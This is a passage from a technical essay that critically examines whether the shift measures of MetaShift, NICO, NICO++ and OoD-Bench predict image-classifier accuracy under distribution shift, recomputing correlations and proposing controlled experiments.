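| cup(coffee), 375 images | bowls: fruits, tray | knife, tray; water, cabinet; computer, lamp; toilet, box |

The MetaShift paper also repeated the dog task with ten classes, adding bears, birds, cows, elephants, horses, sheep, giraffes and zebras. The test pictures still showed dogs with shelves, and only the training pictures of dogs changed.

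Liang and Zou started with ResNet-18, a fairly small 18-layer image network already trained to recognise the thousand classes of ImageNet, and trained it further on the pictures for each task. They randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training pictures, a common way to add variety to a small collection. For ordinary training they used DomainBed, a set of programs for comparing training methods. They note that its version of ordinary training draws pictures from small contexts disproportionately often, so it differs slightly from minimising the average error.

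These are the results for ordinary training, with the distance in brackets:

| Tested class | Nearest | Second | Third | Farthest | Correlation with d | Points lost per 0.1 of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 84.4% (0.44) | 60.5% (0.71) | 35.7% (1.12) | 24.0% (1.43) | −0.99 | 6.1 |
| Truck | 95.0% (0.81) | 86.3% (1.20) | 70.2% (1.42) | 60.9% (1.52) | −0.95 | 4.7 |
| Horse | 96.4% (0.44) | 82.1% (0.63) | 79.3% (0.89) | 72.9% (1.44) | −0.88 | 2.0 |
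| Cup | 88.8% (0.16) | 76.8% (0.47) | 40.1% (1.03) | 27.6% (1.31) | −1.00 | 5.6 |
| Dog, ten classes | 76.2% (0.44) | 63.7% (0.71) | 44.8% (1.12) | 26.5% (1.43) | −1.00 | 5.0 |

The accuracies and distances come from Liang and Zou. The last two columns are calculated from their figures, and the final column is the slope of the line that best fits the four points.

### Within one task, the order holds

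Accuracy falls from left to right in every row of the table. Liang and Zou also trained the network with four methods meant to cope with shifts. Across all five methods and the four two-class tasks, accuracy fell in 59 of the 60 steps from one distance to the next. In the one exception, the network trained with invariant risk minimisation, one of the four added methods, recognised 86.3% of the trucks at a distance of 0.81 and 90.1% at 1.20. In the ten-class version, accuracy fell in all 15 steps.

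The sixty steps are weaker evidence than sixty independent ones would be, because all five methods learned from the same sixteen training sets. Even so, chance is not a plausible explanation. If distance had nothing to do with accuracy, the four results of a task would be in exactly the right order once in 24 times, and this would happen in all four tasks about once in 330,000.

This calculation assumes that Liang and Zou did not choose the training sets with the results in mind. They don't explain why they picked these sixteen from hundreds of possible pairs of contexts. An average class has about 31 subsets, and each training run took less than an hour on a rented machine with four graphics processors. Training on each of a class's other subsets in turn would have taken little more than a day and shown whether the order also holds for contexts that nobody selected.

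The individual correlations deserve less weight than the order. With four points, a correlation has to be stronger than −0.95 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the −0.88 for horses is weak evidence by itself.

Equal increases in distance don't reduce accuracy equally. Accuracy on horses fell 14 points between distances of 0.44 and 0.63, then only 9 points over the remaining 0.81. The small drop from 82.1% to 79.3% is four of the 140 test pictures, which could easily be chance. Accuracy on trucks fell about 9 points between 0.81 and 1.20, but 16 points over the shorter step from 1.20 to 1.42. Within one task, d predicts well which training set will give lower accuracy, but only roughly how much lower.

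Untagged shelves in the nearest training pictures of dogs may also have raised the first accuracy in the row. If so, removing those pictures would make the decline less steep.

### Between tasks, the scale changes

Three of the sixteen training sets lie at almost the same distance from their test pictures. The network recognised 70.2% of the trucks at a distance of 1.42, 24.0% of the dogs at 1.43, and 72.9% of the horses at 1.44.

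Across the sixteen results for ordinary training, the correlation between distance and accuracy is −0.58, so distance accounts for about a third of the variation in accuracy. Subtracting each task's average distance and average accuracy first strengthens the correlation to −0.93. Accuracy therefore falls fairly consistently with distance within tasks, and the overall correlation is weaker mostly because of differences between tasks.

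A developer could try to use the dog results to predict the others. The best line through them is

accuracy = 1.07 − 0.61 × d

This line works surprisingly well for cups, where it is never more than 9 points off. It works poorly for horses and trucks, where all eight of its predictions are too low, by 13 to 53 points. For the farthest horses, it predicts 20% accuracy, but the network scored 73%.

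One reason may be that distances from different meta-graphs are not on the same scale. Some pairs of classes are also easier to tell apart than others. Elephants and horses look less alike than bowls and cups do, and a network that has learned the shape of a trunk can recognize an elephant without relying on the background.

Theory gives little reason to expect one scale relating distance to accuracy for all tasks. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Accuracy on the Curve* that classical theory uses the distance between training and test data only to bound performance. The bound loosens as the shift grows, so it is least informative about large shifts, where a developer would most want a prediction.

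The pooled correlation of −0.58 is somewhat weaker than correlations elsewhere for distances computed from a network's features. In *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), which compares datasets of questions about pictures, the correlation between distance and accuracy after standard fine-tuning was −0.74 for the pictures, −0.63 for the questions and −0.78 for both together. The comparison is loose because these datasets differ in much more than the context of one object, but it suggests that a single measure of distance can predict accuracy better across datasets than d does across MetaShift's tasks.

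### Why the network called most dogs cats

All the test pictures in the two-class dog task show dogs, so an accuracy of 24.0% means that the network classified 76% of them as cats. If the dogs had only been hard to recognise, accuracy should have fallen towards the 50% expected from random guessing, unless the network happened to favour one answer. Because accuracy was so much lower, the network probably associated something in the pictures with cats.

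The classifier most likely relies on the indoor setting. In the nearest training set, the dogs appear with cabinets or beds and the cats with sofas or beds. Both animals are mostly indoors, so the setting does little to tell them apart. In the farthest training set, the dogs appear with boats or surfboards and are nearly all outdoors. The rule "indoors means cat" is therefore right for almost every training picture but wrong for almost every test picture of a dog with a shelf.

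Moving the training dogs outdoors therefore increased their distance from the test dogs and also created a correlation between class and context that was reversed in the test. This makes the task similar to NICO's adversarial setting, in which the training data link the test context with the wrong class. Both changes contributed to the fall in accuracy from 84.4% to 24.0%, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

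The additional training seems to have taught the network to rely on the setting, because the setting was enough to separate these particular cats and dogs. Unfamiliarity with dogs is an unlikely explanation, since the network had already learned a great deal about them from ImageNet, which contains more than a hundred breeds.

The other tasks fit this explanation. Accuracy also fell well below 50% for cups. The test cups appear with coffee, so many are presumably on tables with food, where we would also expect bowls with fruit and trays. The farthest training cups appear with toilets or boxes. A network could learn that a table with food means a bowl, and then get the coffee cups wrong.

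Accuracy on trucks and horses never fell below 60%. The trucks beside airplanes are not in a typical setting for buses, nor are the horses by barns in one for elephants, so a rule based on the setting is not especially likely to give the wrong answer. The farthest training trucks even share a context with the buses, since both include pictures with traffic lights. This would also explain why the line for dogs works for cups but not for horses or trucks. But this explanation was made after seeing the results, covers only four tasks, and relies on inferring what the pictures show from the names of their contexts.

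The ten-class version also suggests that most of the errors at the largest distance were "cat". Going from two classes to ten lowered accuracy, averaged over the five training methods, from 80.4% to 69.4% at the smallest distance, but only from 29.5% to 27.3% at the largest. If the network had been confused about the dogs in general, it should have spread its answers over the eight new animals too, and accuracy should have fallen further. Liang and Zou do not report which wrong answers the network gave, so readers can't check this from the published figures.

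A correlation can also lower accuracy considerably without any new context. Liang and Zou repeated their indoor and outdoor test with ten classes. When they cut the exceptions to the correlation among the cats and dogs from 12% to 1%, worst-group accuracy under ordinary training fell from 64.6% to 33.9%, about twice the drop in the two-class version.

The setting probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Accuracy on dogs fell by 24 points between distances of 0.44 and 0.71, although bags and boxes are often indoors too. Perhaps enough of those pictures were outdoors to create a partial correlation, or the new objects and room layouts were themselves difficult. Counting the training dogs tagged "indoors" in each set would help decide between these explanations.

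The exact percentages are hard to interpret, partly because the test contains no cats. A network that answered "dog" to every picture would score 100%, so a high accuracy could mean that the network recognises dogs, or only that it tends to answer "dog".

Some of the test pictures may also have wrong labels. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) left MetaShift out of *SwordBench*, a benchmark for methods that remove unwanted concepts from image models, after looking through MetaShift's cat and dog pictures by hand. They found several pictures that lacked the animal or object named in the label, including one labeled as a dog with a shelf. They give no error rate. Since the test pictures are the same at all four distances, such errors could raise or lower the accuracies but could hardly cause the steady decline.

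### How to separate distance from correlation

Because the cats do not affect the distance for dogs, a researcher can change the correlation alone by moving only the cats:

| Training dogs | Training cats | d for the dogs | Indoor setting suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| with cabinets or beds | indoors | 0.44 | neither animal |
| with cabinets or beds | outdoors | 0.44 | dog |
| with boats or surfboards | indoors | 1.43 | cat |
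| with boats or surfboards | outdoors | 1.43 | neither animal |

Liang and Zou ran the first and third of these. The fourth is the most useful addition because its dogs are as far from the shelf pictures as in the third, but its cats are outdoors too, so an indoor setting is no longer a sign of a cat. The improvement from the third to the fourth would show how much of the loss came from the misleading correlation. Any remaining gap between the first and the fourth would be a better estimate of the effect of distance.

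The researcher should test on both cats and dogs with shelves and report accuracy separately for each. Otherwise, a change in the network's general tendency to give one answer could look like an effect of context. Moving the training cats outdoors also increases their distance from the test cats, so the researcher should report d for both animals.

There are probably enough pictures. If half of the exceptions in the indoor and outdoor test are cats, the test uses nearly 250 outdoor cats, and a training set of 400 pictures would need 200. The researcher would have to leave out cats with shelves or benches in the background and any picture that also shows a dog.

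Liang and colleagues used a similar control on small pictures of birds, cars, horses and planes. Their network had to tell things that fly from things that stay on the ground, and the misleading clue was whether the picture showed a vehicle or an animal. They always trained on 10,000 pictures, with 5,000 in each class, 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. They changed only the pairing of class and clue, for example by replacing cars with planes and birds with horses, which made the clue more or less reliable. They studied how accuracy on common groups relates to accuracy on rare ones and did not vary distance, but the same balancing would suit MetaShift.

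The researcher would also need a number for the correlation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, use Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association between class and context to 1 for a perfect one. For two classes and two settings of equal size, it is simply the difference between two shares:

V = | share of dogs outdoors − share of cats outdoors |

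If 90% of the dogs and 30% of the cats were outdoors, V would be 0.6. Yao and colleagues report a single V of 0.49 for their whole MetaShift task, not one for each training set. With a separate V for each training set, a researcher could test whether d still predicts accuracy among sets with the same V.

### How one context affects another during training

Liang and Zou also measured, during training, how learning from pictures in one context affects a network's performance on pictures in others. A network learns in many small steps, each of which adjusts it to reduce its loss on a batch of pictures. That adjustment may help or hurt the network on other pictures.

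They took 48 subsets of cats and dogs. They trained on 26 of these, with 50 pictures from each, and held back other pictures from the same subsets for evaluation. The remaining 22 were only for evaluation. After every step they recorded how much the loss had changed on each of the 48 evaluation sets, and how many pictures from each training subset had been in the batch. They then fitted a linear regression for each evaluation set:

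change in loss = b₁ × (pictures from training subset 1) + … + b₂₆ × (pictures from training subset 26)

This gives 26 × 48 = 1,248 coefficients. Liang and Zou display them on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive value means the training subset helped and a negative value means it hurt.

If the batches were random, as is usual, this is better evidence than an ordinary correlation. The number of cats with televisions in each batch is then random, so the method resembles a long series of small randomized experiments. But each coefficient describes the average effect of a single step, and the effects of thousands of steps may not simply add up.

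The most severe conflicts were between indoor cats and indoor dogs. A training step on either group made the network worse on the other. We would expect this if the network was learning to use the setting, because pictures of indoor cats link "indoors" to cats and pictures of indoor dogs link it to dogs. When the training set contains both, the setting no longer helps the network tell cats from dogs.

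Some conflict between cats and dogs is unavoidable with two classes. A batch with many cats makes the network more likely to answer "cat", which helps on all cats and hurts on all dogs. This may be the main reason the effects on cats with televisions and dogs with televisions were roughly opposite. The conflict was particularly strong between animals in the same kind of setting, which is more informative.

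Surprisingly, similar contexts did not always help most. The dog(animal) subset, which shows dogs with another animal, is mostly outdoors, yet it gained more from indoor subsets such as dog(sheet) than from outdoor ones such as dog(truck). Liang and Zou suggest that conflicts force the network to learn features that work in other contexts. The network associates sheets with cats, so it can classify a dog on a sheet correctly only by using the dog's own features.

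If this is correct, the training pictures closest to the test context are not always the most useful, at least when the training set contains many contexts. This doesn't contradict the results of the four tasks, where each training set had only two contexts for the tested class and the other class did not change.

But the comparison has weaknesses. Liang and Zou do not report d for these pairs, so only the subsets' names suggest that dog(truck) is closer to dog(animal) than dog(sheet) is. Dog(truck) is also an odd subset to compare with, because training on it hurt the network's accuracy on all the other dog subsets. Many of its dogs may be small or half hidden inside a vehicle, in which case picture quality would matter more than setting.

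Training on pictures of cats with faucets and dogs with frisbees had almost no effect on the network's performance on other subsets. Liang and Zou suspected that these pictures were too easy to teach the network much. When they left both subsets out of training and tested the network on them, it recognised 98.1% of the cats and 96.6% of the dogs.

These contexts are nominally new, yet the network did far better on them than on the dogs with shelves. Its training data showed each animal in many contexts, including both cats and dogs indoors, so a simple rule based on the setting would not have worked. However, Liang and Zou picked these two subsets because they were easy. The remaining training subsets may also have included similar scenes, such as cats in sinks or dogs on lawns.

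### Later tests of the distance

Only one later experiment seems to have compared accuracy at several values of d, and it is not an independent one, because Liang and Zou were both part of the team. Yao and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task with ResNet-50, a larger network. Their test set has 306 dogs and 235 cats, all with shelves, and they report the accuracy on the worse of the two groups:

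| Distance d | 0.44 | 0.71 | 1.12 | 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Zou, dogs only | 84.4% | 60.5% | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| Yao and colleagues, worse group | 80.1% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 33.2% |

The order is the same, and the correlation with d is again close to −1. The worse group at d = 1.43 is probably the dogs, since the test cats are indoors like the training cats. In that case, the larger network also misclassified about two thirds of the dogs as cats. With the new test set, a network can no longer succeed by always answering "dog", but the confound remains because the training cats are still with sofas or beds while the training dogs move outdoors as d grows.

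Repeating the training changed the results very little. At a distance of 1.12, accuracy varied by about 0.4 points over three runs with different random starting points. The training pictures may not have been the same as in the original task. Yao and colleagues list three sets of training dogs for four distances and write "beach" where Liang and Zou have "bench", though these are probably slips in the text.

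Other groups have mostly used the task at a single distance. *HSFM* and the study by Yadav, Sharma and Yadav both train on dogs with benches or bikes, the set at d = 1.12, so their results cannot show how accuracy changes with d. Accuracy also varies between studies at this distance. Liang and Zou report 35.7% for dogs, while Yao and colleagues report 52.1% for the worse group and Yadav and colleagues report 61.3%. The three teams trained and tested on different numbers of pictures, and at least two used different networks.

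*$A^2$* covers more contexts, but it divides them between training and test by number, not by distance. Removing every training picture that also occurred in the test set left the training set far smaller than the test set. This is a practical problem for measuring distances over many contexts at once, because if the number of pictures differed at each distance, the effect of distance would be mixed up with the effect of having less data.

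Even with a well-controlled distance, accuracy would still depend on the network. *Control+Shift* (2024) tests classifiers on generated variants of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy fell mostly in proportion to a distance based on how far the shifted pictures were from their nearest neighbours in the training data. But networks trained on randomly altered copies of the pictures lost less accuracy for the same increase in distance.

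The two sets of results on MetaShift differ in a similar way. For every 0.1 of distance, ResNet-18 lost about 6.1 points and ResNet-50 about 4.6. ResNet-50 may have lost less because it is larger, or because the test pictures and the measure of accuracy were different. Training both networks on the same pictures and testing them in the same way on the same dogs would show whether size explains the difference.

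## Do the shift measures of NICO and NICO++ predict accuracy?

MetaShift calculates its distance d from tags alone. NICO and NICO++ measure shift by using neural networks to compare the training and test images themselves. Their measures can therefore respond to light, viewpoint and anything else that a network detects. But the results also depend on which network is used, and some of the measures seem to include the errors they are supposed to predict.

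### The Non-I.I.D. Index

He and colleagues measure shift separately for each class. They pass the pictures of the class through a network, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. The Non-I.I.D. Index, or NI, compares the average features of the training and test pictures:

NI = ‖ (average training features − average test features) / standard deviation of the features ‖

The division is done feature by feature, using the standard deviation over the training and test pictures together, so that features with large values do not dominate. The double bars stand for the length of the resulting list, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. Here is an invented example with three features:

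| Feature | Average, training dogs | Average, test dogs | Standard deviation | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

NI = √(1.0² + 0.5² + 0²) = 1.12

The network that He and colleagues used appears to have 50 features. If each differed by half a standard deviation, NI would be 3.5. In a network with 512 features, the same differences would give 11.3, so values from different networks are not comparable. He and colleagues acknowledge that NI depends on the network, and suggest using it to follow trends within the same network.

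NI also doesn't measure differences that leave the feature averages unchanged. If half the dogs in the training images were on bright snow and half in dark rooms, and all the dogs in the test images were in ordinary daylight, a feature for brightness might have the same average in both sets and add nothing to NI.

A more basic problem with using NI to predict accuracy is that it requires labeled test pictures, because it compares training pictures of a class, such as dogs, with test pictures of the same class. A developer who has labeled test pictures can measure the classifier's accuracy directly. NI is more useful for describing how hard a test is than for predicting a classifier's accuracy on unlabeled pictures.

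### A correlation of 0.95 on ImageNet

The main evidence that NI predicts accuracy comes from ImageNet, not NICO. He and colleagues took ten common animals and randomly drew one ImageNet class for each, such as Labrador for dog or Persian for cat. They trained a network on ImageNet's training pictures of these classes and tested it on the validation pictures, doing this three times with different draws. NI and test error had a correlation of 0.95, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, about what a correlation that strong would give with thirty classes.

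The correlation is very strong, but nobody had deliberately changed the contexts in these sets. The Labradors in the test set, for example, came from the same collection as those in the training set. He and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of accidental shift, which is possible. A simpler explanation is that the network that produced the features had also been trained on the training pictures.

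A network might have a single feature, which is −1 for pictures it classifies as dogs and +1 for pictures it classifies as cats. If it classifies all 800 training dogs correctly but half of the 200 test dogs as cats, the average feature is −1 in training and 0 in the test, the standard deviation over all 1,000 pictures is 0.6, and NI is 1.67. If it recognised 90% of the test dogs, NI would be 0.71. Errors alone can therefore more than double NI, even if the training and test dogs come from exactly the same contexts, so a correlation between NI and errors is no surprise.

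NICO offers a check on this explanation. When He and colleagues split the animal pictures at random, each class had on average 800 training and 200 test pictures. If the network treated both sets alike, chance differences would give an NI of about

√(50 × (1/800 + 1/200)) = 0.56

The NICO paper reports an NI of 3.85 for animals under a random split. It attributes the high value to NICO's varied contexts and unusual viewpoints, but a random split puts these in the training and test sets in nearly the same proportions. More likely, the network had fitted its training pictures much more closely than it could fit new ones. It recognised only 49.6% of the test animals. For vehicles, accuracy was higher, at 63.0%, and NI was lower, at 3.20.

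### NI and accuracy on NICO

He and colleagues then changed the contexts deliberately, using the bias settings they had designed for NICO. Their network was small, worked on pictures of 64 by 64 pixels and had no pretraining, which helps explain the low accuracies:

| Pictures | What changed | Accuracy | NI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | nothing (random split) | 49.6% | 3.85 |
| Vehicles | nothing (random split) | 63.0% | 3.20 |
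| Animals | dominant ratio in the test, from 4:1 to 1:5 (training fixed at 5:1) | from 43.23% to 37.17% | 4.17–4.53 |
| Vehicles | number of training contexts, from seven to three | from 44.03% to 40.61% | 4.13–4.34 |
| Vehicles | dominant ratio in training, from 1:1 to 5:1 (all test contexts new) | from 37.07% to 33.73% | 4.44–4.90 |

Accuracy changed in the expected direction in all three experiments. On animals, it fell as the test proportions moved away from the training proportions. On vehicles, it rose as the network saw more contexts in training, except between six and seven contexts. It also fell on vehicles as one context became more dominant. He and colleagues report that NI rose with each kind of shift.

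The NI values for individual steps appear only in plots, so their correlation with accuracy can't be calculated exactly. If the lowest NI in each range belongs to the highest accuracy, then for each 0.1 increase in NI, accuracy fell by 1.7 points in the animal experiment, 1.6 points when the number of training contexts fell, and 0.7 points when one context came to dominate. NI would then predict the direction of the change in accuracy well but its size only roughly, much like d. Even this comparison is uncertain for vehicles, because the range given for the random split, 3.81 to 3.93, doesn't include their NI of 3.20. The other ranges may not describe vehicles either.

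Vehicle accuracy was about 20 points higher on the random split than in the rest of the table, but some of that gap would have appeared even without a shift, because the other networks must have had far less training data. The random split had 8,000 training pictures, whereas the three largest contexts of every vehicle together contain fewer than 5,000, and the training set stayed the same size with up to seven contexts. The changes within each experiment are therefore better evidence than the differences between experiments.

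### Covariate shift and concept shift in NICO++

Zhang and colleagues divide the shift in NICO++ into covariate shift and concept shift. Covariate shift is a change in which pictures occur, such as more dogs on snow. Concept shift is a change in the correct label for a given picture. In their illustration, a circle belongs to class A in the training data and class B in the test data, so a model that has learned the training rule perfectly will mislabel the circle.

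They measure both through disagreement between classifiers. In the simplest version, the disagreement between two classifiers is the share of pictures to which they give different labels. The covariate shift is then

largest value of | disagreement on training pictures − disagreement on test pictures |

over all pairs of classifiers under consideration. If the two sets contained the same pictures in the same proportions, every pair would disagree equally often on both, and the measure would be 0. If they had no pictures in common and any classifier were allowed, some pair would agree on all of one set and disagree on all of the other, which gives the maximum of 1.

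For concept shift, Zhang and colleagues compare the correct labeling rule for the training contexts with the correct rule for the test contexts. They calculate how often the two rules disagree on training pictures and how often they disagree on test pictures. Both the smaller and the larger of these shares appear in their bounds on a classifier's test error:

test error ≤ training error + covariate shift + smaller concept shift

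test error ≥ larger concept shift − covariate shift − training error

"Training error" here means the error on pictures from the training contexts in general, including new ones.

The proof in Zhang and colleagues relies on the triangle inequality. If a classifier and the test rule give different labels to a picture, the training rule must differ from at least one of them. The upper bound takes two steps:

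1. The test error is the disagreement between the classifier and the test rule on test pictures. By the definition of covariate shift, this is at most their disagreement on training pictures plus the covariate shift.
2. By the triangle inequality, their disagreement on training pictures is at most the training error plus the disagreement between the two rules on those pictures.

Adding these gives the upper bound with the concept shift on training pictures. Applying the triangle inequality before moving to the training pictures gives the same bound with the concept shift on test pictures. Both versions hold, so the bound can use the smaller of the two concept shifts. The lower bound follows by reversing each step. If the two rules are far from each other, the classifier cannot be close to both once the covariate shift is subtracted.

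### What the bounds allow

Zhang and colleagues estimated these quantities for NICO++ and several older collections. The last two columns below are calculated from their estimates and leave out the training error. Office-Home contains everyday objects in four styles, including clip art and ordinary photographs.

| Collection | Covariate shift | Concept shift, smaller and larger | Upper bound | Lower bound |
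|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 and 0.537 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 and 0.612 | 0.549 | 0.310 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 and 0.505 | 0.591 | 0.267 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 and 0.192 | 0.490 | −0.146 |

For NICO++, the upper bound allows the test error to exceed the training error by up to 49 percentage points. The real gap is much smaller. In the three standard tests, ordinary training reached 77.1% accuracy overall, and a model trained on the test contexts reached 89.0%. Zhang and colleagues do not report how the ordinarily trained model scores on new pictures from its own training contexts, but if it would score close to 89.0%, the shift lowered its accuracy by about 12 points.

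The lower bound is negative. Since an error can't be below zero anyway, it gives no information about NICO++.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the lower bound as a ceiling on accuracy, and conclude that a good benchmark needs a small concept shift and a large covariate shift. The preference for a small concept shift makes sense, because no classifier can learn a labeling rule that changes without warning. The argument for a large covariate shift is weaker, because lowering the bound means that the inequality rules out fewer accuracies, not that a higher accuracy is easier to reach.

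The shifts were also measured under different conditions from the benchmark accuracies. Zhang and colleagues report that they estimated the shifts from two training and two test contexts at a time, using five randomly chosen classes. The accuracies come from tests with four training contexts and many more classes, so a bound for telling five classes apart doesn't strictly apply to that harder task.

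The covariate shift is probably too low as well. To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues trained pairs of networks to disagree on one set of pictures and agree on the other. The definition requires the largest possible difference, and training finds only the largest one it happens to reach. They show that for a two-class version of the measure, the value is tied to how well a classifier can tell training pictures from test pictures:

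shift = 2 × accuracy − 1

By this formula, a shift of 0.338 would mean that the best classifier could sort only 67% of the pictures correctly. A good network could surely do better with water and grass. With a more realistic covariate shift, the upper bound would be even looser.

### Does concept shift already contain the error?

Nobody has formulas for the correct labeling rules, so Zhang and colleagues used trained networks in their place. They trained one network on the training contexts and another on the test contexts, then ran each network on both sets of images. The estimated concept shift is the rate at which the two networks disagree.

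Consider the test pictures. The network trained on the test contexts should be right about most of them. When the other network disagrees with it, that other network is usually wrong. By the triangle inequality, the two rates can't be far apart:

| disagreement − error of the training-context network | ≤ error of the test-context network

If the networks disagree on 19% of the test pictures and the test-context network is wrong on 5%, the training-context network must be wrong on between 14% and 24%. So the disagreement, the supposed cause of the test error, is roughly the test error itself, measured with a different network.

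The problem is clear in PACS, where a picture's correct label doesn't depend on its style. People easily apply the same rule to sketches and photographs of dogs. Yet the estimated concept shift is 0.43 to 0.54, which would mean that about half the pictures have a different correct label in different styles. The estimate is high because a network trained on some styles often fails on others.

The definition is part of the problem. A network trained on photographs has to give some answer for a sketch, but the photographs do not determine what that answer should be. When training and test pictures hardly overlap, we cannot tell from the data whether the labeling rule changed or the network failed to extend it to the test pictures.

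In NICO++, the annotators used the same class names in every shared context, so the true concept shift should be close to zero. The low estimate of 0.15 to 0.19 means that networks transfer between these contexts better than between the styles of PACS. But because the estimate is itself a result about accuracy, it can't independently explain accuracy.

### Which context is held out

Zhang and colleagues report one covariate shift for NICO++ as a whole. Accuracy depends heavily on which context is missing from training. In one test described by Zhang and colleagues, a ResNet-50 learned from pictures on sand, on grass, in water, in winter, in autumn and in the dark, then had to classify pictures from the other four shared contexts:

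| Test context | Ordinary training | Trained on the four test contexts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 79.9% | 83.7% | 3.8 points |
| outdoor | 77.4% | 83.6% | 6.2 points |
| dim | 74.9% | 84.3% | 9.4 points |
| indoor | 58.2% | 79.1% | 21.0 points |

The indoor pictures are somewhat harder in themselves, since even the model trained on them did worse there. But this explains only about 5 of the 17 to 22 points by which indoor accuracy trailed the rest under ordinary training. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from the choice of training contexts. Pictures of sand, grass, water, winter and autumn are nearly always taken outdoors, so the network had seen few objects in rooms. Its overall accuracy of 72.8% does not show how badly it did indoors.

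The names of the contexts predict this result better than any published measure for NICO++. In another test, the training data included indoor pictures, and none of the four held-out contexts reduced accuracy as much. Accuracy ranged from 73.3% outdoors to 81.0% on sand.

The public part of NICO++ has no indoor pictures, so its standard tests are less extreme. According to Zhang and colleagues, models with ordinary training scored between 71.0% on water and 82.3% on grass. They scored lower than the model trained on the test contexts, by 8 points on grass, 15 on water and 17 on dim pictures.

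The six public contexts would allow a fairer test of shift measures. A researcher could train a model on each context and test it on the other five, which makes 30 pairs in all. They could calculate the distances with a network trained on neither context in the pair, and use the same number of pictures from every subset to keep the amount of data constant. They could also train a model on each test context to measure how hard its pictures are without any shift. This would produce five comparable accuracies for every training context, whereas the published measure gives a single number for the whole collection.

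### Diversity shift and correlation shift

A measure of shift could also distinguish new contexts from changed correlations, which Liang and Zou's experiments mixed together. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, proposed one number for each. They consider only features that do not determine the class, such as the background. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two sets, and correlation shift from features that occur in both but predict different classes:

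diversity shift = ½ × sum, over features in only one set, of | p(z) − q(z) |

correlation shift = ½ × sum, over features in both sets, of √(p(z) × q(z)) × [ sum over classes of | p(y given z) − q(y given z) | ]

Here p refers to the training data, q to the test data, z to a feature and y to a class. For continuous features, the sums become integrals. Both measures run from 0 to 1. If all training dogs were beside benches and all test dogs beside shelves, the diversity shift would be 1. If all cats were beside sofas and all dogs beside benches in the training data, and the reverse were true in the test data, the diversity shift would be 0 and the correlation shift would be 1.

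*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction, and describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. In the terms Zhang and colleagues use for NICO++, however, correlation shift is also a kind of covariate shift, because a picture of a dog on a sofa is labelled "dog" in both the training and test sets, and only the frequency of such pictures changes.

Ye and colleagues place NICO at 0.11 on diversity shift and 0.24 on correlation shift, so they class it with the collections dominated by correlation shift. PACS scores 0.81 and 0.00. But the result for NICO describes a split that they designed to have a reversed correlation. They merged the classes into animals and vehicles and used four contexts. With their two training groups added together, the numbers of pictures are:

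| | Snow | Forest | Beach | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training animals | 30 | 790 | 30 | 790 |
| Training vehicles | 790 | 30 | 790 | 30 |
| Test animals | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Test vehicles | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |

A split that kept all snow images out of training would presumably score higher on diversity shift, so the figures depend on how NICO is split.

They are also surprisingly low for this split. In training, 96% of the forest pictures show animals, compared with 10% in the test set, and the differences for the other contexts are equally large. If context is the only feature that matters, applying the formula directly to the table gives a correlation shift of 0.86, more than three times the estimate. The diversity shift should be 0, since every context occurs in both sets.

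The estimation method probably explains the difference. Instead of using the context labels, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training pictures from test pictures, giving it each picture's class as well. They then estimate how the network's features are distributed in each set. With only 400 test pictures, the network may not have learned to recognise the contexts reliably. The method came much closer in an experiment with coloured digits, where colour is easy to detect, giving 0.67 for a reversal that should score about 0.8.

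Ye and colleagues also calculated NI for the coloured digits. NI fell steadily from 1.40 to 0.57 as the correlation between colour and digit in the test data moved closer to the one in training. It was 0.39 when there was no shift and 10.76 when the test digits were in a new colour. NI ranked the correlation shifts correctly, but one can't tell from NI alone whether a high value comes from a new colour or a reversed correlation.

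Separating the two kinds of shift doesn't make accuracy predictable. Ordinary training reached 81.5% accuracy on PACS, which has a diversity shift of 0.81, but only 63.3% on Office-Home, which has a diversity shift of 0.17. The difference in the number of classes, 65 in Office-Home and seven in PACS, probably matters more than the shift. Ye and colleagues warn against using the size of either shift to measure difficulty, and present the two numbers mainly as a guide to which training methods might help.

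One of their results is a reason for even more caution. ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet whose pictures look almost the same as the originals, has an estimated correlation shift of 0.49. This is twice the estimate for the NICO split in which the contexts of animals and vehicles were deliberately reversed.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

NI and the two numbers from OoD-Bench require labeled test pictures. A developer who has only unlabeled ones can try to estimate accuracy with a method such as ATC, which uses the classifier's confidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of held-back pictures from its training contexts, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of them. If its confidence is above 0.7 on only 75% of the new pictures, ATC estimates an accuracy of 75%.

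*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares many methods of this kind and covers NICO++ in its discussion of the datasets. ATC was among the four methods with the best overall results, but all four failed on many datasets. The other three use different signals, such as whether answers stay the same when the picture is altered or whether models agree with each other. (The method based on altered pictures is called NI, like NICO's index, but the two are unrelated.)

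Subpopulation shifts were especially difficult. On each of the three datasets with such shifts, at most one method achieved a rank correlation above 0.7 between estimated and actual performance, and many had negative correlations. *ODP-Bench* suggests that the reason is overconfidence. In a collection of celebrity photographs, for example, classifiers had learned to associate blond hair with women and confidently labeled blond men as not blond.

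The same could easily happen with cats and dogs. At MetaShift's largest distance, Liang and Zou's network classified 76% of the dogs as cats. They do not report how confident it was, but if it was confident in those answers, an accuracy estimate based on confidence would have been far too high. Confidence helps predict accuracy when an unfamiliar context makes a classifier less confident, but a shortcut can make it more confident in a wrong answer.

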